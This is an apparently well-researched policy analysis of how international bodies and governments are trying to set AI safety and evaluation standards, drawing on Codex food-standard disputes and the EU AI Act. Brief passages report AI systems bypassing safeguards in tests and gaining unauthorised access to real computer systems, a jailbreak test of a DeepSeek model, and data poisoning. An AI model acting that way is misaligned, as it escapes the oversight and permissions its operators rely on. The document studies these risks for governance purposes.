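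Standards for narrower uses of AI may be able to specify more. The ITU's Recommendation F.781.2 covers AI in medical software, and the ITU describes it as specifying test protocols and "evidence thresholds". That term may refer to how much evidence a manufacturer must provide rather than how accurate the software must be. Either way, such a standard is easier to write for medical software than for frontier AI, because medical software has a stated purpose and doctors can compare its answers with what later happened to the patients.

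ISO, IEC and the ITU have not adopted a test for dangerous capabilities, and there is no sign that anyone has put one to a vote, so disagreement has not yet been the obstacle. OIML's overview from October 2026 lists no such project. One likely reason is that several leading AI laboratories do not take part in standards work, and few other companies have the models or the expertise to write a credible proposal. Another is that national bodies with the necessary knowledge may not want to circulate details of a biological or hacking test among dozens of countries.

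The United States would have a good deal of influence over any attempt. It hosts most of the leading laboratories, and its national body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), runs SC 42's secretariat and therefore nominates the chair. The chair must act neutrally, but would have to judge whether objections amounted to sustained opposition. In a dispute about dangerous capabilities, some of those objections would probably come from American companies.

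## How disagreement about a risk changes standard-setting

There is no vote on dangerous-capability tests to study, so evidence about how the members of ISO, IEC and the ITU might handle one has to come from other disputes. Members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body for food standards, voted in 1995 and 2012 on drugs that make farm animals grow faster, and the losing side kept its bans both times. European committees have worked since 2023 on standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and education, under the EU's AI Act.

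### Facts, values and interests

People who argue about a risk may disagree about the facts (whether the harm is real and how likely it is), about values (how much harm is acceptable) or about interests (who gains and who loses from a rule).

Experts could disagree about the facts when interpreting AISI's hacking tests. One might think that a model able to take over AISI's undefended network could also take over a bank's, while another might think the bank's security staff would stop it. Testers could settle much of this disagreement by adding simulated defenders to the network, as AISI plans to do, though no simulation resembles every bank.

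Suppose instead that the two experts agree on what would happen if the developer released the model. Criminals would use it for about one extra serious break-in a year, and thousands of companies would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The experts still disagree about whether to release it because they have different values, and so different views on how many repaired flaws are worth one break-in. More testing could make both estimates more precise, but it couldn't resolve that disagreement.

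People who agree on the facts and share the same values can still disagree because their interests differ. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release would suit companies that keep their models on their own computers. A company that lets anyone download its models could not comply, because it cannot take the copies back. Testing can show what a rule would cost each company, but not who ought to pay. Conflicting interests are often easier to reconcile than conflicting values, such as a disagreement over whether a practice is wrong, because the parties can trade. The companies that disagreed over 5G's error-correcting codes, for example, each got a channel for their preferred code.

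Most disputes mix all three, and the parties have reasons to disguise one as another, because ISO and IEC disregard votes against a draft unless they include technical reasons. A useful check is to ask what test result would change each party's mind. If no result would, more testing will only delay the decision.

### What a committee can do

A committee whose members disagree can respond in several ways, and it often combines them.

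| Response | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the disputed part | SC 42's 2021 report on bias in AI does not directly address fairness | Users get no help with the hardest question |
| Standardise a procedure instead of a result | ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI | A company can follow the procedure and still sell a harmful product |
| Leave the threshold to each country | The test for radio exposure from phones contains no limit | A product can be legal in one country and illegal in the next |
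| Publish a weaker document | ISO/IEC technical reports and specifications | Regulators and courts may give it less weight, and a report contains nothing to enforce |
| Vote | Codex on growth hormones | The losers may ignore the standard |
| Delay | Codex on a hormone for dairy cows | Consumers and companies go without a common rule, and the technology may change |
| Move to another forum | India took its version of 5G to the ITU after 3GPP refused its changes | Rival standards may result, and people outside the new forum may reject its decisions |

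Letting each country set its own threshold works best when they all want to measure the same thing, as with radiation exposure from phones. It works less well when countries disagree about what counts as harm, because each will then want a different measurement.

Weaker documents are easy to agree on because they don't bind anyone. For example, the European committees are preparing a technical report that explains how their AI Act standards fit together. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the report as informative, with neither guidance nor requirements. The report will help companies understand the law better, but it will not give them a presumption of conformity.

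### The 1995 vote on growth hormones

The UN's food and health agencies (FAO and WHO) set up Codex in 1963. Among other things, its members set maximum residue limits, the largest amounts of a drug that may remain in meat or milk. They normally decide by consensus but can also decide by a simple majority vote.

Codex limits are voluntary, but they gained legal weight when the World Trade Organization's agreements came into force in 1995. If a country bases its food rules on Codex standards, the WTO presumes that those rules comply with trade law. A country with stricter rules may have to defend them with scientific evidence. A government that lost an argument at Codex could therefore also face a trade dispute.

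That year, Codex members considered limits for five hormones that farmers give cattle to make them grow faster. Europe had banned this use of hormones since 1988 and also refused meat from treated animals. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session, one group of countries wanted to adopt the limits at once, and the other wanted to wait for a scientific conference that the European Community planned to hold later in the year.

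The delegates also argued about whether factors other than health should count. Earlier in the session they had adopted principles that gave science the leading role while allowing some other factors. Spain, speaking for the European Community, had proposed different wording and opposed the version adopted.

Spain then asked members to adjourn the debate on the hormones. They refused by 31 votes to 28, with 5 abstentions. The American delegation requested a secret ballot, a majority agreed, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Community's observer complained that the secrecy contradicted the Codex Commission's decision to become more transparent, and that it cast doubt on the value of Codex standards.

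Europe did not change its rules. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding and that the ban remained in place (Hansard, 1995). The United States took the case to the WTO. FAO's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Cattle Rejected by WTO* (1997) reports that the panel's interim ruling went against the ban because the ban was not based on scientific evidence.

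The WTO's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that a country may choose a higher level of protection than Codex, but that it needs a risk assessment to support its measure, and that Europe did not have one. The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the United States imposed retaliatory duties on European goods. The Codex vote had strengthened the exporters' legal case but had not opened the European market to their beef.

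### The 2012 vote on ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. An independent expert committee that advises FAO and WHO assessed it in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and recommended limits. Codex members failed to agree on them in 2010, according to a University of Reading account of the next session (2011). They failed again in 2011, when USTR, the US trade office, complained that political considerations had clouded the decision.

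*Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) reports that members voted 68 to 59, with 9 abstentions, against holding a secret vote on the limits. This probably happened at the 2011 session, since the total of 136 matches the number of countries that USTR counted there.

In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU, which had been on the other side of this question in 1995, asked for secrecy. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) gives the results of three ballots:

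- 92 to 41 in favour of voting in secret
- 68 to 64 in favour of deciding on the limits
- 69 to 67 in favour of adopting them

WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) confirms the last count, 69 to 67, and adds seven abstentions. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been a tie. The limits would have failed under the ISO/IEC rules for approving an international standard, which would have allowed no more than 34 of the 136 votes cast to be against.

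The adopted limits allow 10 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram of muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. The scientific dispute was about whether residues at these levels are safe. The FAO/WHO experts thought they were, but the EU's food safety authority found too little data to propose any limit, so it could not rule out a risk.

More research could have narrowed this gap. For example, the experts accepted that lung might need a separate limit if Chinese people ate a significant amount of it, according to a 2012 paper from the American Institute in Taiwan, which represents American interests there. Dietary surveys can show whether they do.

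Research could not have settled the dispute over values. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) bases the EU's policy on both scientific uncertainty and ethical concerns about the health and welfare of the animals. The EU prohibits all use of veterinary drugs as growth promoters, so proof that the meat was safe would not have answered the whole objection. American officials described the opposition as mainly non-scientific, with some justification, but Codex's own principles allow some factors other than science, and its members had never agreed how much those factors should count.

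Countries also had money at stake in the decision on ractopamine limits. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained that the result was a victory for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests, and that a Codex limit makes it easier for exporters to challenge bans such as China's. European farmers, who could not use the drug, would probably have faced cheaper competition if the EU had lifted its ban.

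The EU, on the losing side, rejected the outcome the same day. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) announced that the EU's ban would stay. It named China, Russia, India, Turkey, Iran and Egypt among the countries that had supported the EU's position and would not approve the drug either. China, Iran and Egypt had voted against Europe's motion to adjourn in 1995, so countries did not always stay on the same side.

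The EU's draft conclusions also proposed making such votes harder to win. Under the proposal, Codex would stop work early when consensus looked impossible, or suspend a draft at the last step until members agreed. Some governments wanted to require a large majority for any vote that could not be avoided. In the conclusions ministers adopted that October, the Council of the European Union (2012) regretted that a majority of only two votes had decided the matter. American officials, who had been on the winning side, welcomed the limits but were also uneasy about the vote and said that voting should remain a rare exception.

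At the same 2012 session, the EU and others opposed even asking the experts for a scientific assessment of another growth promoter, zilpaterol. They argued that the assessment would waste money because the EU would block consensus on the drug anyway. Codex members put zilpaterol on the list for assessment after FAO's lawyer advised that this was the consistent practice. Opponents of an AI standard could likewise resist the first study of a dangerous capability, because a published result would strengthen the case for a rule.

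Codex members repeatedly delayed adopting limits for rBST, a hormone that increases milk production. The limits reached the final step in 1995, and in 1997 members voted 38 to 21 to put off a decision. In 2012 opponents raised animal welfare and the possibility that using rBST would increase antibiotic resistance, while the United States and others replied that these issues were outside Codex's mandate. The members asked for and received an updated scientific review. In 2015 they again declined to adopt the limits, after what DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) calls a "mammoth debate". The delay avoided another narrow vote, but by then exporters and regulators had gone twenty years without a common limit.

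### Europe's standards for the AI Act

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the Commission's deadline of 30 April 2025, and the Commission issued a new request that year to match the final law. The new request covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

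In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission listed the main problems they identified when it replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The technical requirements had the wrong level of detail, the standards did not fit together well, and their structure and scope needed work. These are ordinary drafting problems, so disagreement about risk probably caused only part of the delay. Outsiders cannot tell how much it caused because JTC 21's minutes are not public.

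#### Fundamental rights

The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, told Euronews (2025) that the Commission had delegated public policy to a private body. He said standard-setting had never before been used to implement requirements on rights, fairness and bias.

His objection is strongest where engineers cannot choose a measurement without also making a value judgment. Suppose an AI tool screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. The tool accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

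| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Share of accepted people who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

Two experts can accept the same test data on a hiring tool and still disagree about whether it is fair, so a larger test would not end their argument. One calls the tool fair because qualified applicants from groups A and B have the same chance of being accepted. The other calls it unfair because a smaller share of those accepted from group B are qualified, so employers will learn to distrust them. The developer could try to equalise three figures across the groups: the acceptance rate for qualified applicants, the acceptance rate for unqualified applicants, and the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. This is impossible if one group has a larger share of qualified applicants and the tool makes both kinds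 of mistake, accepting some unqualified people and rejecting some qualified ones. A standards committee could require companies to report every figure, but to require that the tool be fair, it would have to choose which figure must be equal.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, but found that the two differed fundamentally in how they understood risk and in what the management system was for. ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A biased hiring tool that never causes trouble for its owner could be a small risk under ISO's definition and a serious one under the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider the effects of AI on people, but the Commission still judged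 it unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own standard.

#### Who writes the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accused large technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google, of promoting lenient standards that could weaken the EU AI Act. The group interviewed more than ten people who worked on the standards, and it described civil society experts as outnumbered and underfunded.

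The Commission disputed this, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also argued that companies have much of the necessary expertise and will be the standards' main users. An association of small businesses leads the working group that drafts several of the most important texts.

Both accounts could be true. The questionnaire counted people rather than hours worked, and an "independent" expert may have corporate clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose their clients. Equally, a handful of interviews cannot establish how often companies got their way. The Commission pays the European trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only one part. The money helps, but a large technology company could spend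 as much on a few senior engineers.

Outsiders can't check who is right. When participants pass on what they heard in meetings, they aren't allowed to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission said that the committee's online platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert. The Commission also refused to release working documents, saying this would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

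The secrecy is harder to justify than in most standards work because the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024 the court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing the finished standards. The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether this interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. In November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

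#### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC hoped to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, but the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that the two bodies' technical boards agreed on at their meeting of 14 to 16 October.

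1. A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working groups would receive these drafts "for information and final comments".
3. National bodies and the public would comment at the enquiry stage, as usual.
4. If a draft passed the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it.
5. JTC 21 would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version.

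Several members of the committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

The last two steps support the objection. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a committee can also skip the final vote, but only if the draft needs no technical changes. Here, a consumer group could point out a serious fault during the enquiry and the standard could still be published with that fault. National bodies could still reject the draft at that stage, but they had less chance to improve it. This shifts influence towards the few people in the drafting group, who probably include those with the most time to spare.

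#### More time for companies

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to postpone the legal deadline for the duties, and its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be in place first, as TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports. Technology companies had lobbied for looser rules and Washington had raised concerns, so the unfinished standards were probably not the only reason.

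EU governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to new AI rules that postpone the obligations for high-risk systems. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must now comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

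The postponement spares companies from guessing what the law requires, but anyone a biased system rejects in early 2027 will lack the protection that the original timetable promised. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the postponement, but because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and Brussels only postponed the problem instead of fixing it.

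The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if no adequate standard appears. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would move the decision from standards bodies to officials and governments. This could end a deadlock, but the Commission would have to supply technical knowledge that it now gets from JTC 21's experts.

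In November 2026, the Commission cited the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, in the EU's Official Journal (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2 December 2026). Companies that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act. The standards for data, human oversight and accuracy therefore still lacked that status three and a half years after the original request.

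Unsurprisingly, a management standard came first. A company can have a good process for checking its hiring tool for bias without JTC 21 deciding which difference between groups is too large. The committee will find that decision harder to avoid in the standards on data and accuracy, unless it leaves the decision to each company.

### Why ETSI's security standard was easier

ETSI finished EN 304 223, its standard for protecting AI models and systems from attack, much faster. The British government published a voluntary code of practice on the subject in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that spring and then into a full European standard, which the national standards organisations approved and ETSI published by January 2026.

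The standard has thirteen principles, which cover a system from design to disposal. For example, developers must work out how someone might attack the system, protect its training data, test its security before release, and supply updates afterwards. One danger is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious examples in the training data.

Few people have a reason to oppose these aims. Neither customers nor developers want criminals to tamper with a model. Manufacturers of 5G equipment could similarly agree that a base station should reject forged messages, although governments disagreed about whether to trust Huawei. ETSI's members did not have to decide whether a model might help someone attack other people's computers, which would have raised much harder questions about what developers may release. They also started from a complete text and did not set a maximum rate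 of successful attacks.

But the subject alone cannot explain the speed. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be secure, and the Commission's request to JTC 21 includes cybersecurity, yet no standard for that requirement had been cited by early December 2026. Legal effect probably matters a great deal too. EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so a company that dislikes one of its provisions can ignore it unless a customer insists. JTC 21's members, by contrast, know that authorities will accept following their standards as proof of compliance. Companies therefore have more reason to fight over each sentence, and the Commission has more reason to send back a vague draft.

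## Which forums governments and laboratories prefer

Most of the governments and companies that have called for common AI safety tests since 2024 have looked for them outside ISO, IEC and the ITU. Government institutes that test AI models compare methods through their own network. OpenAI wants the United States to lead, while China prefers forums where it has an equal vote. Finland, Norway and 18 other countries have raised the idea of a new international institution.

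### The network of government testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members changed the name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025 and made the United Kingdom coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. Governments that disagreed about how much to regulate AI could probably agree more easily on the word "measurement".

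The members work this way because their staff run tests themselves and can compare methods without first agreeing on what any government should do about the results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) argues that agreement among expert institutes should make evaluations easier to compare.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, on Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They tested its general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and how often it made things up instead of relying on a text it was given. The Network called this test a proof of concept, meant to explore testing methods rather than assess the model's safety. The testers learned that small differences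 in method, and in how they optimised the model, could change the results.

In February 2025, Singapore's institute led the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages. People and an AI model both graded the answers, and their grades did not always match.

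Grading errors can greatly distort a result. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful. An automatic grader that catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones will flag about 47 answers in total, more than twice the true number. Another institute with a better grader would report that the same model was much safer.

The third exercise covered AI agents. Singapore's institute led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's institute led tests of hacking ability. The testers again focused on testing methods. The published accounts of the second and third exercises list nine members as participants and do not mention the United States.

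#### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The network advises evaluators always to grade answers in the same way, but lets them prompt each model differently when they want to measure the best it can do. Evaluators who use an AI model as a grader should compare its verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample, which would expose the bad grader in the example above. They should also keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs so that others can check the result.

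The guidance leaves out much of what worries governments. It excludes red teaming, most questions specific to agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something they could not do with an internet search. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still not know whether a model was too dangerous to release. The members plan to work on agents next.

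The institutes also have not settled how much testing is enough. INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators with few resources to start with quick tests and go deeper only if the results might change a decision. This is sensible for a single evaluator, but results from two institutes that stop at different points will be hard to compare. The network's guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

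The main objection to the network as a standard-setter is that it has few members and nobody has to follow its guidance. China, India and Brazil do not belong to it. The United States also has strong influence, even though it does not coordinate the network. The guidance builds on the draft that NIST published for comment in early 2026 and refers readers to that draft for details on many points.

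### How many countries should take part

A small group can work faster, but outsiders have less reason to accept its decisions. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Kristina Fort (2024) compared three possible groups on their legitimacy, their access to expertise, and how quickly they could respond to changes in AI.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
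|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |

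Fort assigns thresholds to the first group because countries with similar values and tolerance for risk are more likely to agree on them. She thinks the United States and China could build trust by agreeing on procedures, such as what to do after an accident. SC 42 suits vocabulary and other standards that need the widest possible participation.

Fort regards these plans as compatible. The institutes could write a standard in the small group and then submit it to SC 42, which could turn it into an international one. They could also advise their national standards bodies or have their own experts nominated to the working groups. Fort hopes public experts in this role would make it harder for companies to capture the process. She also points out that ISO and IEC earn money by selling their standards, whereas the institutes don't depend on those sales and could help make the results more widely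 available.

Some of Fort's ratings look doubtful two years later. The network resembles her first group, and it took about 20 months to produce guidance that covers only the simplest kind of test and sets no thresholds. This is faster than the 36 months an ISO/IEC project may take to reach its approval stage, but the guidance is a much less demanding document. Fort recognised that most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff to write standards. She may also have underrated the expertise available to SC 42 from company engineers. Even OpenAI, once largely absent from standards work, now says it takes part.

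If the first group can agree on a threshold because its members share values, countries with different values have little reason to adopt it when it is sent to SC 42. They might accept the group's test method without the threshold, just as IEC and IEEE wrote the phone exposure standard without a limit.

### American leadership

OpenAI proposed using existing networks of institutes, led by the United States, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026). ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), a summary of a Gizmodo article, reports that the company wants the US government to work with other countries through bodies such as CAISI, the American testing centre.

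OpenAI's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. The company says no fully autonomous version of this is happening yet. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the standards could cover how to measure a model's capabilities, track progress towards self-improvement, oversee automated research, and report incidents. They would include common severity levels, so that "serious incident" would mean the same thing in different countries. They would not automatically require companies to get a licence or government approval before releasing a model.

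OpenAI argues for American leadership partly because different national rules would make tests and incident reports harder to compare, but this reason supports common standards whoever leads. Its other reasons concern American power. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes the company's view that the United States is "well positioned to lead" because it is at the forefront of AI and has great influence in finance, trade and defence. OpenAI also warned that failing to lead could weaken the existing networks of the United States and its allies.

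Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had set out a broader plan twelve days earlier in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He supported mandatory American rules for the few companies that develop the most capable models, and argued that the United States needs credible standards at home before it can lead abroad. He also wanted governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. In crash-test terms, a safety bar is an acceptance threshold, so OpenAI accepts in principle that countries should share them. Lehane did not suggest a number or a particular test.

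CAISI would need more authority for this role. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) asks the American government to make CAISI the country's main institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI already tests models before release, including OpenAI's, and is part of NIST, which has long experience of measurement.

Other countries may doubt that CAISI would be impartial. When the Commerce Department created it from the former American AI safety institute in June 2025, it told CAISI to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". CAISI also tests foreign competitors, and in September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The result may be correct, but the Chinese government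 is unlikely to want CAISI to choose how the world compares the two countries' models.

OpenAI would also benefit from the arrangement, because it could work mainly with a government it knows well and its foreign competitors would have to meet standards developed under American leadership. The proposal could still be sound, since the leading laboratories are mostly American and an international test that Washington opposed would have little effect on them. But the same facts explain why other governments might want safeguards against American control, such as a vote on the final text.

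NIST also influences international standards less conspicuously, through its "zero drafts" project. It writes a preliminary text, invites public comment and offers the result to a standards body. One proposed draft covers the testing and evaluation of AI systems. Receiving a complete text can save a committee months of work, but the country that supplied it has already made many of the choices. Singapore gained a similar advantage with part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119. Other members of SC 42 can still reject or rewrite an American draft, so they have more protection there than they would in a forum led by the United States.

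### Turning existing standards into checklists

OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Appia will write open specifications that translate international standards into criteria an outside assessor can check. ISO/IEC standards for managing AI leave many details to each company, so two assessors may look for different evidence.

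OpenAI says one of Appia's aims is to let assessors reuse evidence from earlier assessments. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot that a small company has built on OpenAI's model and runs in another company's data centre, so that three suppliers each control part of the system. If an assessor has already checked OpenAI against a common specification, the hospital's assessor could reuse that evidence and concentrate on the chatbot.

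Companies have a commercial reason to support such a scheme, because repeated audits cost money. Appia could also update a specification without waiting for an international vote. But the criteria in a specification can change what a standard requires in practice. If a standard requires "adequate testing" and the specification accepts ten runs of one benchmark, the people who wrote the specification have decided what is adequate. They may include the companies that the assessors will examine.

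Appia is also limited because ISO, IEC and the ITU have no standard for testing dangerous capabilities that it could translate. Appia could use other frameworks, such as a developer's own safety policy, but then it would be writing the international test itself.

### China's equal seat

China has little reason to accept US-led standards, and it is not a member of the institutes' network. It has long been active in ISO, IEC and the ITU, where it has a seat and can vote. In its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025, the Chinese government backed these three organisations as places to write standards, including standards on AI safety. At the same time, it proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Hosting the organisation would give China advantages, much as the United States would benefit from leading under OpenAI's proposal.

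American officials and companies distrust some of these forums. Fort cites criticism that the ITU's procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including some large American companies, left as a result. She also mentions American suspicions that Beijing tries to manipulate international organisations. These concerns apply less to SC 42, where the United States runs the secretariat and China would need many allies to pass or block a text.

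China has gone further than ISO and IEC by putting acceptance thresholds into an AI test of its own. Its cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024, and China later turned the document into a national standard. A company that offers a chatbot to the public tests it roughly as follows:

1. Prepare a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the listed risks, and draw at least 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
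2. Draw at least 300 questions that the chatbot ought to refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
3. Draw at least 300 questions that it ought to answer. It must refuse no more than 5% of them.

A chatbot that refused everything would pass the second condition and fail the third. The list of risks includes incitement to subvert state power and other content that the Chinese government bans. A democratic country could easily use the same method with its own questions, but it would not accept a Chinese certificate as evidence that a chatbot was safe. China found it easier to agree on pass marks because one government decided both what counted as harm and how much was acceptable.

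The Chinese authorities' concerns about AI extend beyond forbidden speech. Their AI Safety Governance Framework, now at version 3.0, sets out AI risks and countermeasures. The second version, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles. China and the Western institutes therefore share at least some concerns, though that is far from agreeing on how to test for them.

Fort expected China to hesitate to join a group composed mostly of American allies. She suggested that China and the United States might talk on their own, and thought incident response was a suitable subject. The two governments did roughly this in September 2026. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence'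 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American side called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel could still help with testing. If Chinese and American officials have to tell each other when an AI agent attacks a computer network, they need to agree on what counts as an attack and how serious it is. But neither government has to reveal how it tests its models, and other countries have no part in the talks.

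### A new international institution

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration that would give other states a larger role. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

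The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

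They gave recent events as a reason, saying that AI systems had bypassed safeguards during tests and gained access to real computer systems without permission. They did not name ISO, IEC or the ITU. Their phrase "existing international mechanisms" could cover these bodies, but none of the three verifies what happens inside a company or calls governments together in an emergency.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors can weigh and sample nuclear material, and the agency has an agreed figure for the amount from which someone might make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. AI inspectors have no equivalent quantity to weigh, so states would have to agree on a test method before a "capability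 threshold" meant anything.

Creating the institution would also take time. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. Both superpowers joined it. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories when Finland and Norway launched their declaration. It adds that the declaration is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

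An institution without the United States and China could not inspect most of the leading laboratories. The organisers knew this and kept their plans flexible. According to Enikos' *AI*, a Greek account of an interview with Politico, Finland's president Alexander Stubb preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN but did not want to insist on the UN if that led some countries to reject the idea. Støre said he would be encouraged if the G7 or the G20 took up the work. The declaration does not ask anyone to slow or pause AI development, which may have made it easier for some leaders to sign.

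### The Paris Call

France did not sign the September declaration. Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron secured a separate declaration at a meeting with about 50 politicians, company executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common technical standards and methods would support the framework and keep pace with the models.

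The signatories named the earlier work they wanted to build on, including the September declaration, a G7 meeting and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. None of their examples came from a standards body.

According to the Arabic news site Arab48, the signatories also want to publish evaluation results in a uniform way, except for sensitive information, and to improve warnings about cyberattacks and loss of control. Under the commitments, developers should disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and create ways to shut a model down when necessary.

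Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the published results would go into a public directory. The directory would be useful even without a common test, because buyers could see how each developer had tested its model.

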